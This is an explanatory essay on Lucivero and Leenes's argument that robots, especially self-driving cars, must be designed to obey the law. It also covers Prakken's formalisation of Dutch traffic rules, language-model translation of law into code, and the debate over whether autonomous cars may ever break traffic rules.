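# Federica Lucivero and Ronald Leenes on regulating self-driving cars

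## The argument that robots must be designed to obey the law

Federica Lucivero and Ronald Leenes are European scholars who have written about how the law should treat robots, particularly cars that drive themselves for all or part of a trip. Lucivero works on the ethics of technology and was at King's College London in 2017. Leenes is professor of regulation by technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and directed its Institute for Law, Technology, and Society from 2015 to 2022. The university lists control in autonomous vehicles among his current subjects. Their paper *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots* (2015) appeared in the 2014 volume of the journal Law, Innovation and Technology.

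Lucivero and Leenes argue that because robots are starting to act among people, designers and regulators have to work out how to make robots' behaviour comply with the law. Their worked example is what they call "automated cars". Hardly anyone would defend building a car to ignore red lights. The difficulty is that legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers, who can read a sign, judge a situation and pay a fine. It is not obvious whether engineers can put such law into a machine, whether the machine should always obey it, or who should be responsible for the harm when it drives badly.

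### The RoboLaw project

Both authors worked on RoboLaw, a research project on the law and ethics of robotics. Leenes, Palmerini and four colleagues, including Lucivero, present its main conclusions in *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (2017). They describe RoboLaw as the first project wholly about law and robotics to be funded by the European Commission's research framework programmes. Lawyers, philosophers, ethicists and roboticists from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, Tilburg University, the University of Reading and the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich studied whether existing law could cope with robots and how robots affect people's norms and values.

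RoboLaw's members did not try to write one code for all robots. *RoboLaw*, an October 2014 article on the robotics news site Robohub, explained that the word "robot" comes from science fiction and has no technical meaning in engineering or law. The 2017 article uses programmability as the mark of a robot, meaning that people can inscribe a behaviour in the object and the object can carry it out. By that test, a traffic light is also a robot and differs from a driverless car in complexity rather than type, but no useful statute could cover both.

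The project examined driverless vehicles, robotic prostheses and exoskeletons, surgical robots and care robots case by case, and each raised a different legal problem. European law classed the Da Vinci surgical robot as a medical device and regulated its design and construction, but set no special qualifications for the surgeon operating it. For prostheses, the question was when a device stops being a thing and becomes part of a person's body. For cars, the problem was mostly liability. The project delivered its guidelines to the Commission in September 2014. According to Siegel in *Robot jurisprudence*, they contain a warning against "excessively restrictive" legislation and a recommendation to look at the practical effects and incentives of any new rule.

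*Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots* came out four months later. In it, Leenes and Lucivero start instead with a claim about robots in general and then explore it through a single application.

### Four ways to steer behaviour

The argument builds on a scheme by the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who in the late 1990s identified four means of regulating behaviour: law, social norms, the market, and architecture, which he called code in the case of software. To curb speeding in a residential street, for example, a legislator can set a limit and fine those who exceed it, neighbours can glare at fast drivers, an insurer can charge those drivers more, or the town can put a speed bump in the road.

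The speed bump is the stock example in this literature. Van den Berg (2011), in *Techno-elicitation*, compared it with a road sign that sets the same limit. A driver can pass the sign at any speed without discomfort, but taking the bump fast is uncomfortable and may damage the car. Leenes and colleagues call this the self-enforcing nature of code: people decide for themselves whether to follow a legal or social norm, but a device can prevent them from breaking it. Leenes's favourite case is the DVD region code. Film companies divided the world into regions and had the division built into discs and players, so a viewer cannot play a European disc on an American machine.

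Lawyers call the practice of steering behaviour through technology techno-regulation. Van den Berg and Leenes, in *Abort, Retry, Fail*, describe the idea behind it as relatively straightforward: somebody turns a norm into computer code or physical architecture, which then allows some actions and not others. Regulation by design, the phrase in the 2014 paper's subtitle, means building a norm into a device so that the device follows it or makes its user follow it. That small "or" matters a good deal for cars. (Lessig's list has grown since. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, a textbook on the regulation of technology, works with eight means: command, competition, contract, consensus, communication, code, claims and compensation.)

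### From Asimov to the traffic code

Leenes and Lucivero begin with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose three laws of robotics are the best-known rules anyone has proposed for machines. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. These laws shaped how people imagine a future full of robots, but the engineers who build robots ignored them as futuristic and worked on locomotion, obstacle avoidance and automatic learning. Leenes and Lucivero write that between morality and function "lies a vast gap".

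Lucivero and Leenes give everyday examples. A social robot in a hospital should not interrupt a mourning family. A robotic cleaner that collects waste from the streets has to observe traffic regulation, and so does an automated car. None of this requires a machine with a conscience, but avoiding obstacles is not enough either. A robot can steer around the relatives at a bedside and still be in the wrong room at the wrong moment, and a car that never hits anything may still drive on the wrong side of an empty road. The case for separate work on legal compliance rests on examples like these, which are convincing.

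Lucivero and Leenes then distinguish three relationships between regulation and robots. Laws *on* robots are rules that a legislator imposes from outside. A recent example is the European Union's 2022 type-approval regime for automated driving systems, which Leenes mentions in his textbook. Laws *by* robots use the machine to regulate a person's behaviour. The 2017 article gives the example of a care robot that switches off a cooker an elderly person may have left on. Laws *in* robots are norms that programmers write into the machine to govern its own behaviour, as when a car's software contains the speed limit.

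Leenes and Lucivero also distinguish regulation of human behaviour from regulation of robot behaviour. Laws by robots regulate humans, and laws in robots regulate machines. Laws on robots can do either, because a legislator can tell a manufacturer how to design and produce a robot, or can attach consequences to what the robot does once it is in the street. The three headings therefore cover four situations: law on design and production, the robot's influence on its user, law on the effects of the robot's behaviour, and code that governs the robot's behaviour. A self-driving car can be in all four at once. Its maker needs approval to sell it, the car may remain stationary until the passengers have buckled up, a court may order someone to pay for a collision, and the software keeps the car below the speed limit.

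Lucivero and Leenes conclude that the "artificial agency" of robots requires designers and regulators to ask how to make robot behaviour comply with legal norms, and that regulation by design "offers a means for this".

The residential street example shows why agency should make the difference. Three of Lessig's four means (law, norms and prices) work on a driver who minds being fined, disliked or charged more. Even the speed bump works largely because the driver wants to avoid a jolt. A self-driving car has no such concerns. Law, norms and prices still influence its manufacturer and owner, but only the software controls how the car takes the next corner. With an ordinary car, the manufacturer must follow rules about the product, such as those on brakes and headlights, while the driver must follow rules about conduct, such as giving way. When the car drives itself, the manufacturer becomes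 responsible for the rules about conduct as well.

The argument does not need a rich notion of agency. The 2017 article quotes the American scholars Neil Richards and William Smart, who define a robot as a constructed system that displays physical and mental agency but is not alive. They add that it need only *appear* to an outside observer to have agency, as a car does when it chooses when to merge. The conclusion is also modest. "Offers a means" leaves room for other means and implies nothing about how well this one works on rules as loosely worded as those of the road.

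### Can anyone regulate a robot?

One objection is that "regulating robots" is a loose way of talking about regulating people, because only someone who can understand a rule, choose to follow it and be held to account for breaking it can obey it. On this view, a self-driving car that stops at a red light is no more obedient than a thermostat. If anyone is obeying the law, it is the company that built the car.

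In much of the field's vocabulary, regulation is directed at people. Van den Berg noted in 2011 that scholars of law and technology take regulation to be the intentional influencing of *human* behaviour, even when the tool is a machine. Writers on Asimov's three laws have similarly shifted the focus to people. Frank Pasquale, in a 2021 article published by Brooklyn Law School, proposed four new laws of robotics for the people who build robots. Hedlund and Persson, in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (2024), examine how much safety the original three would provide as a framework for humans to obey.

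A draft European Parliament report on civil law rules for robotics reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. It says that unless robots one day become self-aware, Asimov's laws must bind designers, producers and operators, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code". Robohub's *Law-abiding robots*, which quotes the passage, calls the claim both insightful and wrong-headed. If the only problem is that machines cannot bear duties, engineers can still build cars that keep to the speed limit, and the dispute is about what to call that behaviour, but if norms cannot be turned into code, regulation by design fails. A commentary of the same name from the Oxford Martin School answers that, at least for cars, programmers can make a robotic car *try* to follow traffic rules, so that in some sense it understands the law, if unreflectively. How well the car succeeds depends on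 the rules.

The 2017 article seems to support the objectors, but a footnote qualifies this. Leenes and colleagues define regulation as the intentional attempt to influence the behaviour of people, or of other entities with a legal capacity to act. Robots have no such capacity, though they allow that robots may acquire it in the longer term. Robots are therefore not the "regulatee", the party whose behaviour the regulator wants to influence. The regulatees are the people who design, build or work with robots, so Leenes and colleagues prefer the phrase "robotics regulation" to "regulating robots". The footnote to that sentence adds a contrasting point, citing Leenes and Lucivero's earlier paper for how robots "indirectly are regulatees by means of their design".

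Lucivero and Leenes probably did not change their minds. The later article has six authors, so a sentence in it is weak evidence of what any one of them had come to think, and the two statements are compatible anyway if "regulatee" can refer to two roles. A regulatee can be the addressee of a rule, who must know it and who suffers if it is broken, or the one whose conduct the rule describes. A human driver fills both roles, so nobody had much reason to separate them. With a self-driving car, the manufacturer is the addressee and the car does the driving. The word "indirectly" in the footnote reflects this distinction, as does the 2014 paper's phrase about regulation "whose scope" is robot behaviour, which leaves the addressee open.

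Some of the disagreement is also just about what "regulation" means. Van den Berg quotes her Tilburg colleague Bert-Jaap Koops, who defined it as the intentional influencing of "someone's or something's behaviour", which would include a car's. In his textbook, Leenes describes a related dispute. The regulation scholar Julia Black defined regulation as an attempt to alter the behaviour of others, and Karen Yeung pointed out that this leaves out the airbag, which reduces harm without changing what anyone does. A speed limit coded into a self-driving car seems similar, since the passenger behaves no differently. Leenes adopts a wider working definition from Yeung, about producing an outcome in a sphere of social activity, which covers a coded speed limit. By the end of the same chapter, though, he again describes regulation as an attempt to change others' behaviour, and adds that its target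 is rarely the technology itself and more often the practice of its designers or the context of its use.

Under the indirect reading, there is no point in fining a self-driving car that runs a red light. The authorities have to act on the company, which has to change the software. The people involved can read the traffic code and argue about what it means, but the car has only the version of it that the engineers managed to build into the software.

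## Can traffic law be built into a car?

In *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, Leenes and Lucivero examine Dutch traffic rules. Henry Prakken, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law, revisited their examples in a 2017 reply. By his account, Leenes and Lucivero found many things in the rules that would be hard to program. Prakken agrees about some of them but thinks his field has already solved others.

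The Dutch Road Traffic Act 1994 sets out a few very general duties. The Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990 rank below it and contain the detailed rules, such as who gives way to whom and which lights to use.

### Obstacles in the Dutch rules

Leenes and Lucivero pointed to open-textured terms, whose application to new cases nobody has settled in advance. Prakken's broadest example is Article 5 of the Act, which forbids road users to behave in a way that causes or could cause danger, or that impedes or could impede traffic. In narrower examples, the Regulations require drivers to keep right "as much as possible", which presumably does not mean driving right against the kerb, and to stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably.

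The rules also conflict. Article 15 of the Regulations requires drivers at a junction to give way to traffic from the right, but it also requires drivers on an unpaved road to give way to those on a paved one, and everyone to give way to trams. When a car comes up a dirt track from the right, the general rule gives it priority, while the exception gives priority to the car on the paved road. Lawyers settle this with a priority rule, in this case the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one. Leenes and Lucivero accepted that such principles settle many conflicts, but warned that subtler ones might remain.

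Other rules are clear to any human but hard for a machine to follow. Article 16 forbids road users to cut across military columns or motorised funeral processions, so a self-driving car must be able to recognise both. Leenes and Lucivero thought the technology of 2014 could not do this. Prakken quotes an MIT Technology Review report from that year that supports their view. According to the report, Google's car detected pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels and could not have recognised a police officer waving at traffic to stop. The car might well have avoided hitting the officer, but it would not have obeyed the order.

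Leenes and Lucivero also argued that a car needs to respond to social cues to serve both aims of traffic law, safety and efficiency. People on the road settle many small questions with a gesture or eye contact. A car that cannot interpret a pedestrian's "after you" can stay safe by waiting, but it holds up the traffic behind it.

Leenes and Lucivero's most interesting worry was that tests for self-driving cars might rest on an incomplete or oversimplified picture of traffic law. The cars at the time had no explicit model of the law. Developers usually tested them against "play books", collections of scenarios that the car had to be able to handle, and any such collection contains an implicit picture of the law. For example, a play book might include junctions with cars and junctions with trams, but no unpaved roads. A car could then pass every test and still pull out of a dirt track in front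 of traffic. Developers would not find the gap by checking the play book against the law, because they had not written down which rules the scenarios were meant to cover.

### Three ways to make a car lawful

Prakken sorts the possible designs into regimentation, reasoning and training.

Regimentation means building the car so that it cannot do the unwanted thing. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2022), in *Smart automotive technology adherence to the law*, describe an early scheme by Charles Adler, in which magnetic plates in the road activated the speed governor of any passing car and slowed it to 24 km/h. In a modern version, engineers would compare the car's behaviour with a formal model of lawful driving before it went on sale, and the car would never check its own behaviour against the law. The drawback is that engineers would have to foresee the situations the car will meet, and they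 cannot foresee all of them on an open road.

With the reasoning approach, the car's software stores the rules explicitly and computes what they require as the car drives. This handles unexpected combinations of circumstances better, but the software can apply an exception only if somebody has included it.

Training means the car learns lawful behaviour from a large number of examples. Prakken thought most developers already relied heavily on this, and quotes a Google report from March 2016 about giving the car "lots of practice in a wide range of situations". Developers can test a trained car, but they cannot guarantee that it will drive lawfully. Prakken is not very worried about the opacity of such systems, because a car has to drive lawfully but does not have to produce a justification for its behaviour in court, where a log file may be enough.

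He argues that all three approaches need a formal specification of traffic law. Whether a manoeuvre is legal depends on how several rules rank against each other, so engineers have to reason reliably from the whole set, and do so again when the law changes. Linking a piece of the design to an article of the code is not enough to show that it complies. He also proposes fixing the play books by specifying the law formally and linking the tests to it.

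McLachlan and colleagues object that legal reasoning inside the car would take too much computing for split-second decisions, and that the languages best suited to legal rules are not the ones used to run cars. They would rather have engineers use the legal software while designing the car, to get feedback on the design in progress. Their objections to having cars reason about law are good, but a little unfair to Prakken, whom they cite as an example of that approach, because his specification is just as useful to an engineer whose car never reasons about law.

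### Keeping right, in logic

Prakken shows what such a specification could look like with three Dutch rules, slightly simplified:

- Article 3(1): on a public road, the driver must keep to the rightmost lane.
- Article 13: on a motorway in a traffic jam, the driver need not keep to the rightmost lane.
- Article 82(1): the driver must do what an authorised official orders.

One way to program these articles is to leave them as they are and add priority rules. Article 13 prevails over Article 3(1) because it is more specific. Article 82(1) prevails over both because Article 84 gives officials' instructions priority. On a quiet motorway, only Article 3(1) applies, so the car keeps right. In a jam, Article 13 also applies and conflicts with Article 3(1). Article 13 prevails, so the car may choose its lane. If an officer then waves the car out of the right-hand lane, it must leave that lane.

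This version stays close to the legal text, but no rule in it can be trusted alone. Article 3(1) reads as an unconditional duty until one has checked everything that outranks it. Prakken therefore suggests converting the ranked rules into a second version that has the exceptions written in:

- Article 3(1): on a public road, *if no exception to Article 3(1) applies*, the driver must keep to the rightmost lane.
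- An exception to Article 3(1) applies if and only if the car is on a motorway in a traffic jam, or an official orders it not to keep to that lane, or some other listed exception holds.
- Article 13: on a motorway in a traffic jam, *if no exception to Article 13 applies*, the driver need not keep to the rightmost lane.

The words "if and only if" make the list of exceptions complete, so the program can rule out an exception when none on the list applies. An engineer who wants the car to take the fastest lane in a jam can now link that policy to Article 13 and its exceptions without consulting a ranking.

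Article 13 needs its own exception for officials, but Prakken seems to have made a mistake in writing it. His exception covers an order *not* to keep to the rightmost lane, which doesn't conflict with Article 13. The conflict arises when an officer directs a car in a jam *into* the right-hand lane. In the printed version, Article 13 still applies, so the car both must and need not keep right, and there is no longer a ranking to decide between the two. Deleting "not" fixes this. That an expert made this mistake with only three rules is a decent argument for his proposal that software should do the conversion.

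Prakken is more optimistic than Leenes and Lucivero about conflicts between rules. He considers the problem of reasoning with ranked rules essentially solved, and the Dutch code is unusually helpful because it contains many of its own priority rules. Signs prevail over general rules, temporary signs prevail over permanent ones, and the lowest of several speed limits applies. He mentions a conflict that no statutory principle settled. Drivers who reverse, turn or change lanes must give way to all other traffic, but the Supreme Court established only in 2002 that this duty overrides the other rules on giving way. Nobody could have programmed the right answer before then, but the difficulty was a gap in the law that human drivers faced too.

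Engineers have since overcome the logical part of this obstacle. They have written much larger sets of rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) describe formal versions of German motorway rules and of parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, all of which took experts a lot of work by hand. Researchers are still working on ranking. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) concerns cars that cannot satisfy every rule at once and should break the ranked rules as little as possible.

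### From vague words to numbers

Prakken agrees with Leenes and Lucivero that logic does not help with open texture. He thinks the problem is smaller in traffic law than elsewhere, because drivers can coordinate only if the rules are fairly precise. But Article 5 forbids any manoeuvre that would cause danger, even one that the Regulations allow. It therefore acts as an unwritten exception to every detailed rule, and no programmer can list all the cases where it applies.

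Prakken's own field has programs that reason about vague terms from past cases. But their designers mostly built them to help advocates argue both sides of a dispute, while a car approaching a junction needs a single answer. Dutch judgments on traffic accidents are also too few and too inconsistent for a machine to learn from. His more practical suggestion is to give the car a policy that safely satisfies the vague rule without capturing its full meaning. Industry and government could agree on such policies as standards.

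Section 4 of Germany's road traffic regulations, for example, generally requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model makes driving decisions, and a separate program checks them against formal versions of this and other rules. The developers did not want to put the rules in the model's instructions because the model might interpret them ambiguously. Their version of the distance rule uses the speed of the vehicle ahead and the maximum braking of each vehicle, and assumes that the one in front can brake harder.

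School physics gives the minimum safe gap between two cars. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* stops in *v*²/2*a*. If two cars are travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and the leader brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 metres. A follower that manages 8 m/s² needs about 56 metres, plus 15 more if it takes half a second to react, so the gap should be at least 26 metres. If the engineers assume 6 m/s² for the follower, perhaps because the road may be wet, the gap grows to 45 metres. Section 4 gives no braking rates, so whoever picks them decides what "large enough" means for that car.

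Choosing cautious numbers can also cause legal trouble. In November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View, California, noticed traffic backing up behind a Google self-driving car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. The officer stopped the car for impeding traffic but did not write a ticket, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A first for Google's self-driving car* (2015). Californian law forbids driving so slowly that it blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless safety or the law requires it. Prakken thinks the same behaviour would have violated Article 5 in the Netherlands.

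Google, whose project later became Waymo, had chosen the low speed, so it was not the result of a software error in applying the law. Waymo's *A need for the right speed* (2015) explained that slow prototypes were easier to develop and generally safer, since a vehicle has twice the kinetic energy at 35 mph that it has at 25. It added that other drivers could pass on the larger roads, which usually have two or three lanes. The incident shows that the duties not to endanger others and not to obstruct them leave a limited range of acceptable speeds, and that a large safety margin can put a car below that range.

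Even a rule that contains a number leaves choices to the programmer. In an experiment presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each worked alone for two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets, using the recorded speeds of a Toyota Prius and a matching file of speed limits. One of the three groups had instructions to implement the letter of the law, while others had a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

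The data covered one commute of about an hour. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some programmers allowed a tolerance and others did not. They also had to decide whether ten consecutive readings above the limit were ten offences or one. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all said no except one, who would accept if she could build in an exception for herself.

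Much of that spread comes from counting offences, which a self-driving car does not have to do. It only has to stay under the limit, but even this can be difficult. The Prius sometimes went over on hilly roads with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. An engineer has to decide whether to treat the limit as a target or a ceiling and, if a ceiling, how far below it the car should aim.

There is some evidence that putting a lawyer on the team, the obvious remedy, is not enough. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the American bankruptcy statute to turn into software. Six of the teams paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. Even these mostly produced tools that gave wrong legal advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. Bankruptcy law is very different from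 speed limits, and a car company has far more time and money than these teams had. But the company should worry about unnoticed errors, which are what Leenes and Lucivero feared from play books.

### Language models and learned driving

Language models can also be used to turn legal text into code. Zin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 by having it translate twenty rules into Prolog, a programming language built on logic. German courts had derived all twenty from a single road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids drivers on a road with a solid white line from using the oncoming lane to overtake. A correct translation depends on facts the rule leaves out, such as that the line separates opposing traffic, and it must not forbid overtaking altogether.

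The model translated 12 of the 20 rules correctly when the researchers gave it worked examples and asked for a direct translation. It got 15 right when they gave it no examples but told it to identify who does what, describe the scene in words and then write the code. With so few rules, a difference of three is at most weak evidence that the second method is better. GPT-4.1 was also well behind the newest models when the paper appeared in September 2026, so 75 percent should not be taken as the limit of what models can do. The rules are still a fair test of open texture because they come from courts' interpretations of a single road marking.

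A car also needs to find the rules that apply where it is. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a small language model match each one to the road situations it covers. Before further training, the model found about 96 percent of the right situations, but only 19 percent of its matches were correct. It would link a provision to pedestrian crossings merely because it mentioned traffic lights. After the researchers trained it on a structured catalogue of situations, 76 percent of its matches were correct and it missed hardly more than before. They then ran the system in a test car to monitor compliance in real time. A design by Cai and colleagues, described in the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), comes closer to Prakken's reasoning approach.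 One program retrieves the local rules, and a language model separates binding requirements from safety advice before it judges a manoeuvre.

Jian and colleagues write that the driving models in most self-driving cars learn from data and have no explicit representation of traffic law, and they blame this for a run of recent violations. Tesla's driving system broke lane and signal rules during a trial in China, a Waymo taxi stopped illegally and held up emergency crews, and a Baidu robotaxi stopped inside a junction and caused long queues. These incidents are little evidence of how often such cars break the law, since Waymo alone provided more than 14 million robotaxi trips in 2025. It is also uncertain whether the lack of explicit traffic law caused them. A car that stops in the middle of a junction may have failed to make sense of the scene, and a better grasp of the traffic code would not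 have fixed that.

Object recognition is the obstacle that has shrunk most. By late 2015 Google had taught its software to identify different sirens and flashing lights, and Waymo now runs a million driverless rides a month, which would hardly be possible if its cars saw people as blurs. It is less certain that they would recognise a funeral procession. Progress in reading gestures and eye contact is harder to judge, because neither the number of trips nor a score on legal texts measures it.

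The play-book problem now takes a different form. Jian and colleagues reduced 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of features and worked out by hand what the law requires in each. The result is close to the set of tests Prakken asked for, with the law written next to them, and anyone can check it for missing rules. But the driving model being tested is still a network trained on examples, and nobody can tell by inspecting it which rules it has learned.

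Some rules make little sense for a self-driving car, even if engineers translate them well. British drivers must use all their mirrors effectively throughout a journey, and McLachlan and colleagues ask whether a car with rear-facing sensors needs mirrors at all. They also ask who should keep children's seat belts fastened when there is no driver. That duty could pass to the car, which would have to stop, or to the nearest adult passenger, and a legislator should make that choice.

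## Should a self-driving car be able to break traffic rules?

Even if engineers could build the whole traffic code into a car, they would still have to decide whether the car may ever break it. In the abstract of *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, Leenes and Lucivero write that automated cars "will have to observe traffic regulation", without mentioning exceptions. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* reports no view of theirs on deliberate rule-breaking.

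Leenes and colleagues came a little closer to the question in a 2017 article. They point out that a car hardcoded to drive on the right could never enter the United Kingdom, so it has to cope with rules that vary and change. Adapting to different rules is not the same as being allowed to break them. They also warn, in a passage about surveillance robots, that hardcoded rules are often too rigid to allow for context. These remarks could be used to argue for exceptions to traffic rules, but Leenes and colleagues do not make that argument.

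Prakken mentions the case of a vehicle standing still where other drivers may not change lanes. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a street with a solid line down the middle, and the self-driving car behind it can see that the oncoming lane is empty. Most human drivers would go round the van. Whether the car should do so depends on three questions that people often confuse: whether the law makes an exception, whether a car may commit violations that police and other drivers tolerate in people, and whether a passenger may order the car to break the rule. Mistakes are a separate matter. The Waymo taxi that stopped illegally and held up emergency crews also broke a rule, but presumably nobody at the company had decided that it should.

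### The case for strict obedience

Self-enforcing norms are usually effective, but those who impose them may lack the right to do so. Leenes and colleagues call this the dilemma of effectiveness versus legitimacy. The film companies that devised the DVD region code did not have the authority of a public legislator. Traffic rules, by contrast, have the backing of a democratic legislature, which gives them what the article calls "a high degree of legitimacy due to their pedigree".

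Leenes and colleagues do not conclude that cars must never break the rules, but their argument could easily be extended to that conclusion. If a manufacturer programs its cars to cross solid lines when the road looks clear, it creates its own exception to the legislature's rule, and in that respect the car resembles the DVD player.

Strictly obeying traffic rules should also make cars predictable. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) argues that if people expect self-driving cars to stop at every red light, a car that sometimes doesn't may be driving without reasonable consideration for others. It also cites a study by Noah Goodall that found other vehicles hit automated cars from behind 4.8 times as often as human-driven ones. Goodall thought that where and when the cars stopped at junctions probably contributed. This finding fits the argument imperfectly, because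 a car can stop exactly where the law requires and still surprise the driver behind, who expected it to roll through as people do.

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law and proposes reforms, asked the public whether self-driving cars should ever be allowed to speed or mount the pavement. It received 178 responses, including some from carmakers, police forces, charities and private individuals. Reed and colleagues reviewed the published answers. Some respondents would never let a car speed. They feared that any tolerance would become the real limit, and argued that a manoeuvre that requires speeding should not be started, or should be abandoned. They also had a good answer to the complaint that human drivers get some leeway. They said this leeway dates from a time of inaccurate speedometers and weak enforcement technology and allows for short lapses of attention,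 so a car that continuously measures its own speed doesn't need it.

On this view, the car waits behind the van. If the van's driver is gone for twenty minutes, everyone loses patience, but the fault lies with whoever parked there. If the rule is silly, the legislature can add an exception, as the Dutch did when they exempted drivers in motorway traffic jams from the duty to keep right.

The argument from pedigree is a little weaker than it looks, though. Legislators make traffic rules knowing how police enforce them. As Reed and colleagues point out, police often respond to minor breaches with a warning, and most breaches go unnoticed. A self-driving car records its speed and position all the time, so the authorities could in principle find every infringement. Applying the same rules with no leniency would treat self-driving cars more strictly than human drivers, and it is not obvious that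 any legislature has chosen to do that.

### Exceptions within the law

Some of what people call breaking the rules is legal. Prakken gives the example of someone who speeds slightly, or drives safely through a red light, to get a wounded person to hospital. Under a general principle of Dutch law, a person may violate a criminal provision when that is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, so the driver may go through the red light. Other exceptions are written into particular rules. Dutch drivers may use the motorway shoulder in an emergency. British courts will not convict someone of driving on a footpath if they prove they did it to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency.

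Where no written exception fits, courts can sometimes fall back on unwritten principles. Prakken cites an American case, discussed by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his share of the inheritance. The inheritance rules contained no exception for this, but the court refused his claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. Prakken concludes that a car built to follow the law, exceptions included, runs little risk of ignoring ethics. In traffic, law and ethics almost coincide, since both are meant to get people around safely and efficiently.

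The engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton reach a similar ranking by drawing on Asimov's laws of robotics. In their chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, a collection on automated driving, they consider adding a fourth rule, that the car must obey traffic laws unless doing so would conflict with the first three, which protect human life. They expect that society would accept this.

A self-driving car may struggle to recognise when an emergency justifies breaking a rule. Reed and colleagues report respondents' views on mounting the pavement in three situations described by the Law Commission. A majority would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, although the Highway Code tells human drivers not to. About a third would allow it just to keep traffic moving. Others would never allow it, because children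 and people with poor sight, hearing or mobility may not be able to get out of the way. Even at walking pace, the car would have to check that the pavement was clear and avoid frightening somebody sitting outside a café. Reed and colleagues doubt that programmers could list in advance every situation that justifies the manoeuvre, or that any set of training examples would cover them all.

Having to choose between killing a pedestrian and killing a passenger is a real problem for self-driving cars, but perhaps a less frequent one than the literature suggests. Prakken thinks researchers should spend less time on it, because such cases hardly ever come before Dutch courts. The closest case he found involved a driver who swerved at night to avoid a deer and crashed into another car. The Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself.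 Dutch judges mostly consider whether more careful driving beforehand might have avoided the dilemma.

None of this lets the car pass the van. Nobody is in danger, so necessity does not apply. Prakken calls the manoeuvre illegal but socially acceptable, though his own reading of Dutch law leaves some doubt about whether it is illegal. On that reading, Article 5 overrides the detailed rules whenever following them would endanger or impede traffic, and a car that waits behind the van impedes the traffic behind it. A judge might well decide that the van is the one impeding traffic, but a programmer has to choose an interpretation before any judge has ruled.

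### Violations that people tolerate

Gerdes and Thornton move on from emergencies to ordinary driving, where people seem to treat traffic laws as guidelines. Drivers on American highways commonly exceed the speed limit and would be surprised to get a ticket for going a few miles per hour over. They use the shoulder to get round a car waiting to turn left, and cross into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked vehicle. They also roll through four-way stops, which at first left Google's cars waiting for everyone else to come to a halt.

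Gerdes and Thornton ask whether a self-driving car should treat traffic laws as constraints or as costs. If a law is a constraint, the car considers only manoeuvres that comply with it. If it is a cost, the car adds a penalty for breaking it to its other costs, such as delay and risk, and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. They think the second approach is closer to how people drive, since drivers choose a speed by weighing the time saved against the chance and price of a ticket.

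Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a programmer sets a penalty of one point for each second of waiting and 90 points for crossing a solid line. With a clear view the risk is negligible, so the car passes the van if it expects to wait more than 90 seconds. Suppose instead that the van is just before a blind bend, where crossing carries a one in 100,000 chance of a head-on collision, and that the penalty for a collision is 100 million points. The risk then adds 1,000 points, so the car will wait up to 1,090 seconds, or about 18 minutes, before crossing. A car that treats the line as a constraint never crosses it, as if the penalty were infinite.

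The cost approach describes human drivers well, but that is a weak reason to build cars that way. A driver who crosses the line to avoid a long wait decides for one car on one street, while a company that writes 90 into its software decides for its whole fleet and in effect replaces the legislature's rule with a number to be weighed against other factors.

Prakken is more cautious and says we should see the car's behaviour as "rule-guided" instead of rule-governed. Legal rules are then one factor alongside social conventions, goals and common sense, and these other factors sometimes outweigh them. But even a rule-guided car would need the formal specification of the law that he calls for. He describes a 2013 proposal by Philippe Morignot and Fawzi Nashashibi for cars that could break traffic rules when appropriate. Their system could take a manoeuvre's illegality into account, but it had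 no rules for working out whether the manoeuvre was illegal.

Some of the Law Commission's respondents would let cars speed a little, but none would let them go much over the limit. According to Reed and colleagues, respondents suggested letting a car speed to finish overtaking before it meets oncoming traffic, or to slow gradually to a lower limit instead of braking sharply. Some would allow this for only five or ten seconds. The braking example is not very convincing, since a car with a map can start slowing before it reaches the lower limit. Keeping pace with surrounding traffic is a better reason. Differences in speed make collisions worse, and respondents feared that frustrated drivers would overtake a slow car dangerously. Speeding to keep pace is also the purest case of a tolerated violation, because there is no emergency and the only justification is that everyone else is doing it.

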